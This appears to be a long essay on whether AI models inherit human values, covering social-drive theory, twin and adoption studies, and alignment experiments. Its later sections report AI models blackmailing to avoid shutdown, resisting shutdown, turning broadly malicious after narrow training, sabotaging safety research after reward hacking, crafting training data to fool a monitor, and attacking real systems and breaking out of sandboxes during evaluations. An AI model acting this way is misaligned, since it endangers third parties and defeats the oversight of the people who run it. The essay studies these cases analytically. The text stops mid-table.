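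This is a good reason not to expect empathy to arise in an AI by luck, but the comparison fits a language model less well than a robot arm. A language model learns to represent human pain during pretraining, and post-training then seems to build the assistant's persona partly from what the model has already learned. Humans understand others by reusing the mental machinery they use for themselves, and a model may do the reverse, portraying itself with machinery it learned for portraying others. If so, some of the same overlap between self and others would exist in the model.

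The overlap between how people process their own pain and other people's doesn't by itself make anyone kind, since a skilled torturer also imagines pain vividly. It may not even explain why people wince when someone else is hurt. A child who flinches at other people's stubbed toes soon learns that her own toe is fine, and brains generally stop reacting to things that never hurt. If the flinch lasts a lifetime, something innate probably keeps making it unpleasant to think about a friend in pain.

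### Four social rewards

In *Social drives 1*, Steve Byrnes proposes that this something is a single "compassion / spite circuit", centred on a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The circuit would produce pleasure or displeasure depending on how another person seems to feel, whether you see them as a friend or an enemy, and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
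|---|---|---|
| You see them as a friend | Sympathy reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: it feels good when they like you and bad when they don't |
| You see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

It isn't obvious how an innate circuit could respond to a friend in another city. Byrnes explains this with spiders. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to a big spider in plain view, but not one that reacts to news of a spider under the bed. If only the visible spider were unpleasant, you could feel better by closing your eyes, and you would gradually learn not to worry about hidden spiders. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because learned circuits, the Thought Assessors of his general theory, can also set off the innate reaction, so a situation that merely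 resembles the original produces real displeasure. That would explain why people don't unlearn the wince at a friend's pain, since the thought of that pain is itself unpleasant whatever happens to their own toe.

Approval reward spreads in the same way, and Byrnes thinks this is how people come to be honest when nobody is watching. As he describes it in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), a child at first feels good when someone she admires is looking at her and is pleased. Later, imagining that person's approval is enough. The imagined person can also know things the real one couldn't, such as her plans and wishes, so her wishes start to feel good or bad depending on whether the people she admires would approve of them. She comes to feel ashamed of wanting to get away with a lie and good about wanting to be truthful,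 and she ends up proud of being honest.

Byrnes gives saving money for a car as another example. He says the saver is usually rewarded at once, by feeling proud of the plan and telling friends about it, or at least imagining telling them, even though saving seems like doing something unpleasant now for a reward in three months. He thinks approval reward affects most people thousands of times a day.

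Rewards in machine learning rarely work like this. Suppose a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following rules, so it could still break them in private. The robot's reward depends on what its owner sees, whereas a person's approval reward depends on what that person is thinking. An AI that learned mainly from rewards would therefore have no approval reward unless its programmers wrote one in, which they don't yet know how to do.

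All of this is a hypothesis. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, nobody has found the neurons that would mark a person as friend or enemy. The theory's main support is that it explains a lot of everyday behaviour with a few parts. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology reached a similar view of pride by a different route. It describes pride as an internal forecast of how much more others would value you if you did something. If the forecast is too low, you give up on things that would have earned you respect.

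Neither account ties pride to honesty in particular, so a child who grew up admiring thieves could become proud of stealing. Even if Byrnes is right about the drives, someone still has to show the child what is worth being proud of.

### Who deserves the credit for decent children

Pope and Belrose think that raising children is an encouraging precedent for AI. In a passage quoted in Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they point out that parents can't inspect or edit a child's brain and can influence it only crudely, by setting an example, rewarding and punishing. Yet most people absorb their culture's values fairly well and treat others reasonably. Pope and Belrose admit that many people are selfish when they can get away with it and that children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. But gradient descent changes a network directly, so they expect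 developers to have more control than parents do.

Byrnes replies that this argument mixes up two explanations of how children become kind. One is that innate drives make children want to fit in, imitate others and be liked, and the other is that adults make them kind by controlling their rewards and experiences. He leans towards the first. To him, saying that we shape children into kind adults sounds almost as absurd as saying that we shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. He accepts that parents can certainly ruin a child by starving it, isolating it or exposing it to lead, but he credits evolution when a child develops normally.

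If he is right, the success of crude parenting tells us little about AI, because parents start with a learner who already wants their approval. Pope and Belrose answer that for AIs "we are the innate reward system". Byrnes objects that raters supply adult preferences, which differ from innate drives. An innate drive behind laughter, for example, would probably involve hormones and obscure signals in the hypothalamus, and would look nothing like an adult's sense of humour. He might agree that post-training captures adult preferences well.

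Capturing adult preferences might work better than copying the drives, because it would avoid reproducing childish behavior such as tantrums. The greater difficulty is that a rater usually sees the model's reply but not the reason for it. A rating therefore usually can't take motives into account as a conscience can, and in this respect it is closer to the robot's button.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that lessons which work on children won't work on AI. In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, they say the Soviet attempt to produce a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man failed because human nature was less malleable than the planners believed. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues instead that human values can't be mostly built in, because one species produced both the Jains, whose religion forbids harming living things, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan.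 Both examples can be right, since a state may be unable to train selfishness out of people even though cultures differ enormously in whom they allow people to kill.

### What twins can and can't show

Twin studies try to measure the influence of genes and upbringing. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions. Let h² be the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, and c² the share that comes from whatever twins in one home have in common. How closely the twins resemble each other, measured as a correlation, should then be

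identical twins: r₁ = h² + c²

fraternal twins: r₂ = h²/2 + c²

and so h² = 2(r₁ − r₂) and c² = 2r₂ − r₁. The first of these, h², is the trait's heritability.

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits, virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. Applying the two formulas to some of the average correlations it reports gives the following results.

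| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared upbringing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traits | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Height | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.53 |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

"Everything else" includes measurement errors and experiences that only one twin had. Across all traits, the original studies' estimates average 0.49 for genes and 0.17 for shared upbringing. Polderman and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how researchers chose a statistical model for each trait after looking at its correlations.

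Social values stand out in the table because fraternal twins resemble each other in them almost as much as identical twins do. This suggests that home and community influence values a great deal and genes rather little. The figures are rough, because few studies covered such traits and hardly any of the twins lived in Africa, Asia or South America. Still, on this evidence, upbringing affects people's values much more than it affects their temperament.

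Heritability measures how far genetic differences explain differences between people in a particular population, not how much of a trait is innate. A figure of 16% therefore doesn't mean that innate drives contribute only 16% of human values. Genes build the four chambers of the heart, but nearly everyone has four, so there is almost no variation for genetic differences to explain. Likewise, if nearly everyone has approval reward, a twin study won't detect its contribution to decency. *Missing compared to what?* quotes a similar remark by a researcher who had earlier found strong genetic effects on personality in twins: "the structure of personality is inherent in the evolved phenotype". The phenotype is the organism that genes and environment together produce.

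The same point limits what Byrnes can conclude from these studies. He cites heritability research as his main reason for attributing adults' personality differences more to the strength of their drives than to their childhoods. The table's near-zero figure for shared upbringing supports him on personality. But it shows only that differences between ordinary homes matter little, and almost every home in these studies had adults who talked to the children and objected when they hit each other. If every home provides something essential, a twin study can't detect its effect. Twin studies may also exaggerate the role of genes. *Heritability of personality*, which combined results from many studies, reports heritability of 0.47 in twin studies but only 0.22 in family and adoption studies.

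The influence of genes and family on political attitudes also changes with age. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood, but family influence grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left home, and it stayed stable for the rest of adult life. These findings may mean that parents determine a child's politics only until the child leaves home.

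In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) studied 1,440 German twin families with twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. They expected genes to matter more with age. But according to PsyPost's *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently*, genetic influence stayed about the same, while the influence of surroundings that only the twins shared rose from almost nothing at 15 to a substantial level in the twenties. The researchers suspect that twins start talking about politics with each other and with friends once they can vote.

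Parents also seem to have a lasting influence on some attitudes. Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021) reports a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. Adoptees share their parents' home but not their genes, which helps separate the two influences. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the home environment parents provided mattered most for general political orientation and egalitarianism. So G. A. Cohen had reason to suspect that his egalitarianism came from his upbringing.

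### Children who missed the ordinary minimum

Homes in twin studies are too similar to show what happens when a child gets almost no care. The English and Romanian Adoptees study came closer to testing this. It followed 165 children who had spent between two weeks and 43 months in Romanian institutions before British families adopted them, along with 52 adoptees from within Britain who had not suffered such deprivation. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* reports that the Romanian children were often malnourished and confined to cots, with few toys and very little human contact. Most arrived with severe delays in mental and social development, then recovered rapidly in their new homes.

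Recovery varied with the time spent in an institution. Children who had spent less than six months in one had about the same low risk of later difficulties as the British adoptees. Among the 101 who had stayed longer, 26 showed autism-like features in childhood, according to *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces much of the adoptees' adult depression and anxiety to early developmental problems, which had made it harder for them to find work and keep friends.

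These children presumably had the usual human drives at birth. The results suggest that the drives can develop normally after a bad start, but only with some human contact within the first year or so. That counts against crediting evolution alone, though Byrnes explicitly allows for harm from extreme isolation. The study shows that neglect damages social development, but it doesn't show that neglect makes people less moral. The researchers measured things like attention, mood and friendship, and a lonely or anxious adult can still be honest and kind.

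### What different societies count as fair

Comparisons between cultures come closer to measuring moral conduct. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports bargaining experiments in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders, farmers and others. In the main game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with another, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Players who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

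No society behaved like that. Average offers ranged from about 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted nearly all offers, however low, while some players among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea turned down offers of more than half. In their societies, a large gift puts the receiver under an obligation. Offers tended to be higher in societies that traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation for a living. Individual differences in wealth, age or sex explained little of the variation.

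The results fit the idea of shared drives with local content. Players everywhere seemed to care about something besides the money, but what they considered a proper offer depended on where they had grown up. Someone's society would be a better predictor of their offer than anything about human nature in general.

Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, goes further and denies that humans inherit any machinery specialised for social rules. She instead offers a cultural explanation of how people comply with norms, enforce them and comment on each other's behaviour. If she is right, a model is missing less of what humans use to learn norms. Human text also contains an enormous number of comments on other people's behaviour. But learners have to care about approval and disapproval to learn from them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that from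 early in human history, approval and disapproval worked as reward and punishment, and so passed norms on.

### Raising a machine

Some people still think developers should learn from parents. Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that a sufficiently capable AI's training will matter more than what it is made of. He says that relatively few kinds of mind work well, and that accurate networks tend to form the same concepts, such as detectors for curves in image classifiers. Since values are built out of concepts, he expects the same pressures to push values in similar directions. He even thinks octopuses that had invented modern AI would have reasonably human values, because they would first have needed chip factories and a world economy, which require cooperation on a huge scale.

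Viteri doesn't find this entirely comforting. He expects AI to become clever before it becomes wise, and to later regret "its teenage years where it killed people", so he sees the job of alignment researchers as being good parents.

Byrnes answered in the comments that a loving family can't raise a rock. When Viteri protested that he was talking about AI, Byrnes imagined a chess program that wanders around the house until it finds a board and then plays against itself for ten years. This AI would live in a loving home but learn only chess. He also imagined an AI that learned to predict a video of family life. If the mother said "How are", it would finish her sentence. It would never say it was hungry when it was, and it would learn to ignore any internal hunger signal it was given, because the signal wouldn't help it predict the video. Children play with each other because they want to, and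 Byrnes thinks a programmer who built in that desire would be supplying nature as well as nurture.

Viteri granted that programmers have to build something in but thought that a little would be enough. He and Byrnes disagree partly about what counts as nurture. A human's reward system is innate, but developers choose a model's rewards along with its data, so Viteri counts both as nurture. Byrnes could agree that training in this broad sense determines a model's values, but that would not help a developer who doesn't know what to reward.

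In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also looks to child-rearing. She points out that humans have always had to create intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. Caregivers manage this by passing on what earlier generations learned while giving children a protected place to experiment. Grandparents, older siblings, teachers and unrelated adults all take part. Gopnik also contrasts care with the bargains between equals that dominate theories of morality. A father extends his own interests to include those of his helpless infant, rather than trading favours with the child.

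This is a good description of what parents achieve, but it doesn't explain how to achieve it with a learner that lacks a child's drives. It also describes an outcome that many developers don't want. Parents can accept that a teenager will reject some of their values, partly because one teenager can do only limited harm and will have to live among other people. Someone trying to build a corrigible AI is less willing to let it experiment with its own goals. Gopnik's father and infant may be a better model of how a powerful AI should treat people than of how people should train it.

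Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, base a specific training proposal on the comparison with upbringing. They think adding values after pretraining is like "putting lipstick on a pig", because the model has already formed its habits of reasoning. They would have an existing model with reasonably good values rewrite the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I". *Moby Dick* would become a book that "I" am reading today, and information about forestry would come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The material would go from simple to complex, for instance from definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to hard dilemmas in journalism or medicine. They hope that values and skills acquired together would be much harder to separate later.

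The proposal has no experiments behind it, but there is some evidence in its favor. Tice and colleagues found that descriptions of well-behaved AI in pretraining improved the finished assistant, which suggests that the content of early text matters. But the student would get its values from its teacher, along with any faults that nobody had noticed. The proposal also imitates the record of a childhood rather than its mechanism. A child feels bad when her grandfather tells her off, while a network trained on the rewritten text is corrected only for failing to predict the sentence in which the "I" says it feels bad.

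### Whether text can stand in for drives

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, sees language models' lack of innate drives as mostly good. An animal's drives help keep it alive, for example by making it spit out a bitter berry that might be poisonous. Language models have no body to keep alive, so he thinks they have no motive of their own to preserve themselves or dominate anyone. They still absorb human values from patterns in human text. But if models can learn kindness from text without the drive behind it, they can presumably learn the wish to survive in the same way. Models have already resisted being shut down in tests.

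Byrnes agrees that today's language models often behave as if they had approval reward, and he thinks this is because they imitate people who have it. Pessimists reply that such behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes says he can't tell who is right.

Byrnes suggests that certain sociopaths may lack approval reward, which would make them a partial test of whether knowing the norms is enough for good conduct. They grow up with the same stories and lectures about honesty as everyone else, and can often imitate decency well while it suits them. This suggests that in humans, learning the norms without having the drive doesn't reliably produce good conduct. However, sociopaths also have greed, boredom and lust, and a language model may have no such motives that conflict with the norms it has learned. Whether it acquires equivalents depends on its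 training, and rewarding it for finishing tasks by any means could create one.

Even a model that imitated people perfectly would lack the lifelong correction that innate drives provide. When a person makes a cruel joke and sees her friends' faces fall, the sight hurts, and this kind of correction continues even in situations that nobody has written about. Text records how people reacted in the situations they faced, and a model has to extrapolate to others. Once training stops, people's disappointment does not change the model's weights. Developers can collect complaints and retrain it, which provides some of the same correction more slowly.

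But innate drives do not guarantee decency. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and there are easier ways to end the unpleasantness than helping. Byrnes lists several: looking away, seeing the sufferer as an automaton or as unimportant, deciding that he is doing fine, or coming to regard him as an enemy, which makes his pain a source of pleasure. The desire for approval can make matters worse. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris cares about loyalty, Carol can impress her by getting angry with someone disloyal. The drive that makes people proud of their honesty also makes them seek status and join in punishing others. It is unclear whether it would keep someone honest who had nothing to fear from other people's disapproval.

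In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes therefore suggests giving a brain-like AI sympathy and approval reward but leaving out the two hostile drives. He would keep approval reward partly because an AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin to make them feel good. In humans, sympathy creates some temptation to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but approval reward restrains it because people we admire would be appalled. Human decency seems to depend on a balance between drives, and that balance differs from person to person.

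Developers of language models can't leave out the hostile drives in this way, because the people who wrote the training text had them. A model may never feel spite, but it also has no innate sympathy to make it prefer the decent people in the text to the spiteful ones.

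## What experiments show about the values training produces

A model has no innate sympathy, but training might give it something that works equally well. Researchers can test this by offering a model thousands of choices and retraining it to see what changes. Their results are relevant to value inheritance, but several that seem to support one side of the debate are consistent with both.

### Whether models have values, and whose

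A model that in effect tossed a coin whenever someone asked for its preference would have no values worth worrying about. To find out whether models do better than this, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 models choose between pairs of events by answering "A" or "B", and asked each question 20 times, half of them with the options reversed. They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each event x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

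P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability. Suppose one event has an average utility of 1.0, another has 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5. A model with these utilities should choose the first event about 79% of the time.

If someone reliably prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea, no set of scores can describe their preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that Mazeika and colleagues sampled formed a loop like this. For GPT-4o, scores fitted to some of its choices correctly predicted 92% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random. Larger models were generally more consistent.

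More capable models also had more similar scores, even when they came from rival companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the companies pretrain on much of the same text. If so, the result favours inheritance. But the companies also use similar post-training methods, and the study doesn't separate the two influences.

Some of the preferences were ugly. When asked directly, models denied that one group's lives matter more than another's, but their choices implied that they valued some groups' lives more. In one illustration in the paper, one American life is worth five Norwegian lives. In some cases models valued themselves above humans. Larger models were less willing to accept big changes to their own preferences, but they were also more averse to gaining power by coercion.

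Critics of inheritance can point out that these preferences survived post-training. But the reluctance to change may itself be inherited, since people also resist having their values altered by force, as Carlsmith notes. Inheritance would then have produced a trait that someone trying to build a corrigible AI doesn't want.

It is unclear how much these choices matter for conduct. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" about human lives will imply some exchange rate even if it would never act on one. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the small model Llama 3.1 8B picked the highest-scoring option only 37% of the time, though larger models did so more often.

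A widely used psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz arranges 19 human values in a circle. People who prize independence tend to like variety, which sits next to independence on the circle, and to care less about conformity, which sits opposite. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a standard 57-item questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five sets of instructions. With plain instructions, the models' answers did not show the human pattern. But when the models were told to answer as a person with one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, the pattern across their other answers closely matched the human one.

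The failure under plain instructions isn't necessarily evidence against inheritance, because the human pattern describes differences between people. If one woman filled in the questionnaire 300 times with no memory of her earlier answers, the small variations in her answers probably wouldn't show the pattern either, however firm her values were. The success with the other instructions is more informative. It shows that models have learned which values go together in people, which supports the early steps of the inheritance argument, but it doesn't show which of those values the ordinary assistant holds.

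Asking a model about its values may not reveal which ones guide its choices. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models 3,000 invented dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has overstated how well an experimental medicine works, but reporting this would deprive terminally ill children of it. They ranked 16 values for each model by how often it chose each value over the others. They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values were more important. The stated rankings were, if anything, slightly opposed to the rankings based on choices, with correlations of −0.12 and −0.32. Privacy, for example, ranked 14th in both models' answers but first in their choices.

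People also say one thing and do another, so this gap favours neither gradient descent nor upbringing, but it is a good reason not to rely on a model's description of itself. The models' choices hardly changed when they had more time to reason. All the leading models gave privacy a high priority, but they differed on care. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked it among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 ranked it tenth and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eleventh. In one dilemma, a model is asked only to grade the technique of a pupil's essay, which contains a coded cry for help. Of these four models, only Gemini and DeepSeek reported it. If the models' pretraining text was broadly similar, the difference probably came from what each company did after pretraining.

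### Putting a value in on purpose

Developers can move a model's preferences towards a target. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the model's agreement with the majority on test questions rose from 73% to 91%. The citizens were language models playing people drawn from US census data, so the experiment doesn't show whether real citizens would have liked the result.

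A more revealing test is whether a new value spreads to other cases and lasts. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose compassion for animals because it gets little attention in ordinary training. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented documents in which respected institutions find that considering animal welfare leads to better results. The documents contained no claim that anyone ought to care about animals. They trained another copy on conversations in which an assistant gave compassionate answers. Both copies then answered 26 new questions on subjects such as farming and city planning, and another model graded the answers.

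| Stage | Score after documents | Score after conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Before any further training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The copy trained on the documents had a large lead, but 5,000 examples of unrelated training eliminated it. The comparison is uneven because that copy had learned from about 27 times as much relevant text as the other copy. Oddly, the other copy became more compassionate through training that had nothing to do with animals. The score probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion, so some of the changes in the table may have little to do with values.

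The copy trained on documents about animal welfare also showed more compassion for humans, whom its documents never mentioned, than the copy trained on documents about urban density. This advantage survived some later training. The spread to humans supports inheritance, because it is what one would expect if the network already had a general concept of compassion for the documents to strengthen. But the copy lost its lead on compassion for animals, which supports the critics, who doubt that installed values will last. Tice and colleagues had found that the effects of such documents persist. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since they started from a model that had already been through post-training.

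Training a model to express one value can also instill others that the training did not target. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to express each of 15 values. They took existing pairs of replies and rewarded whichever reply showed the target value. They define a value only as a trait that shows in what a model writes, so they did not measure motives. Related values tended to appear together. For example, models trained for justice also expressed fairness, and models trained for honesty also expressed respect and transparency.

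Other effects were harder to predict. Training for any of the 15 values made models more inclined to validate whatever the user felt, and models trained for humour more often claimed to have a physical body. Training for empathy or honesty made models refuse more harmful requests, while training for deception or violence made them refuse fewer, and training for creativity reduced refusals even more. The grouping of related values supports inheritance, since the same values go together in people. The extra validation supports the critics, because a developer who trains for honesty and also gets some flattery has not produced the values they intended.

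Arora and colleagues took models that had already been through post-training, then trained and instructed them to express deception. The models mostly expressed transparency and accountability instead. This is encouraging, although the researchers had fewer than 2,000 examples of deception to train on.

Anthropic has had some success in stopping its models from resorting to blackmail in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic mainly blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive, according to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. Its researchers suggest that the best remedy may be training on new stories in which an AI behaves ethically. Every Claude model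 released since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to The Next Web (2026).

If Anthropic is right about the cause, this is good evidence for inheritance, since stories produced the fault and other stories helped to remove it. But a perfect score is weaker evidence once developers have worked on the problem that the test measures. In summer 2026, Anthropic searched for other serious misbehaviour in simulations, using models from six developers, and found more (Anthropic, 2026). It also described a case outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer who maintains public software rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

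### When narrow training changes the whole character

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a far worse side effect. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" to mean that narrow bad training has made a model broadly bad.

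In the control experiments for *Emergent Misalignment*, training on secure code did not make the model misaligned. Neither did training on insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The code was equally bad with or without that reason, so the difference apparently came from what writing it implied about the writer. In a talk of the same name, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, explains that the misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger was present. That model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

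Others have reproduced the effect under many conditions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier small models. The effect appeared in three model families, and in a model with only half a billion parameters. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it by training reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

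Models learn to cheat when a flawed task rewards it, which is more likely to happen to a commercial assistant by accident than training on insecure code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways too. When researchers had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work, as Evans recounts in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns the part of a bully in a school play.

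The persona selection model would explain these results, because under it each example is evidence of what sort of character the assistant is. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that a model can also be trained to be bad in one narrow way by adding a penalty that discourages other changes. Without the penalty, training tends towards general badness, which fits the examples better and is harder to disturb. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes related work that traced the internal patterns behind the bad character to pretraining documents.

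Emergent misalignment supports the claim that models learn human concepts of character, because the misbehaviour resembles stock human villainy more than the pursuit of some unimaginable goal, and it depends on intentions, as human judgements of character do. But it also gives critics a strong argument, because it shows how easily further training can replace a decent character with a bad one. Research cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that common remedies can hide the misalignment except in certain contexts, so developers may not notice it.

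Narrow good training may also make a model better in general, a possibility Zershaaneh Qureshi mentions as "emergent alignment" in her summary of the 80,000 Hours interview. The increase in compassion for humans after training on animal welfare may be a small example.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can corrupt a model even after developers screen it. They told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor like those Anthropic uses. The Claude model could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded. The researchers had deliberately given it an advantage over the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. The experiment doesn't show that data like this turns up by accident, so it isn't evidence for either side on what models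 inherit from ordinary text. But it does mean that developers can't infer that a model has good values from training data that all looked harmless.

### Whether people change like this

Chiu and colleagues note that people's values stay fairly stable over periods such as weeks. A programmer who spends a summer writing careless code doesn't usually start admiring tyrants, and most of us would be astonished if one bad habit at work changed a friend's whole character.

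The comparison is not entirely fair, because a model in narrow training sees almost nothing except the bad examples. The programmer has family and friends who would object if she became cruel, and her innate drives make their disapproval unpleasant. A closer human case would be someone who secretly harmed customers all day, every day, with no other company or occupation. Such a person might well become worse in general. It would be unethical to run that experiment on people, so we don't know how much of the difference comes from the learner and how much from the conditions.

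Human behaviour can also change suddenly without much change in values, as Milgram's obedience experiments suggest. With models, a change in the disposition itself is more worrying, because training alters the same parameters that the model uses for everything else. A released model doesn't normally change this way just from talking to users, so the danger comes from whoever trains it next.

This gives asymmetric trust some support. On present evidence, an ordinary adult's character is harder to overwrite than a model's, even if part of the reason is that nobody has the means to overwrite a person's. However, a developer who notices the damage to a model can restore an earlier copy.

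### What Claude did on the open internet

In 2026, mistakes in setting up some safety tests gave several Claude models a chance to do real harm. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but there was. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and in September Anthropic added a fourth and published a much fuller assessment.

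In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all of this was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

Claude Opus 4.7 understood that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped the attack when it later realised its mistake. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after trying to abandon the task.

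Anthropic identifies recklessness in these cases, along with biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The investigators found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. People also talk themselves into believing what their plans require. The incidents are therefore better evidence that models have human faults than that they have alien goals, but they don't show that the faults came from human text. Anthropic could not find a single cause, though it suspects that rewarding models for cheating contributed a lot to the differences between models.

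The incidents are also evidence that the models don't behave dependably in unfamiliar cases. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. However, a faulty setup can't explain all of the behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there too.

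### What testing allows with models

Anthropic's investigators returned Mythos 5 to a point in the attack, changed the evidence, and let it decide again, which no court could do with a human defendant. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual pieces of evidence to copies of the model that had not seen the rest of the exercise. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, which strongly suggests that the original had not read the evidence impartially.

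The research model that called off its attack on discovering that the victim was real did so mostly by luck. When the investigators reran that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the runs. If a person had called off the attack, we would probably have credited her conscience, and nobody could have rerun her decision to check. Opus 4.7's conduct did respond at least partly to a relevant reason, since it became much less likely to attack when the investigators added clues that it had no authorisation.

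Developers can even train a model to behave worse for comparison. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat, then tested it and eight ordinary models in a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The version trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the others never did. Because Anthropic chose the training, this is better evidence about the effects of training than twin studies can provide about the effects of upbringing.

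Two other simulations showed clearer differences between the ordinary models. One was an exercise like those in the incidents, with no permitted solution. The other gave the models tasks they could finish only by breaking out of a closed environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to break out |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
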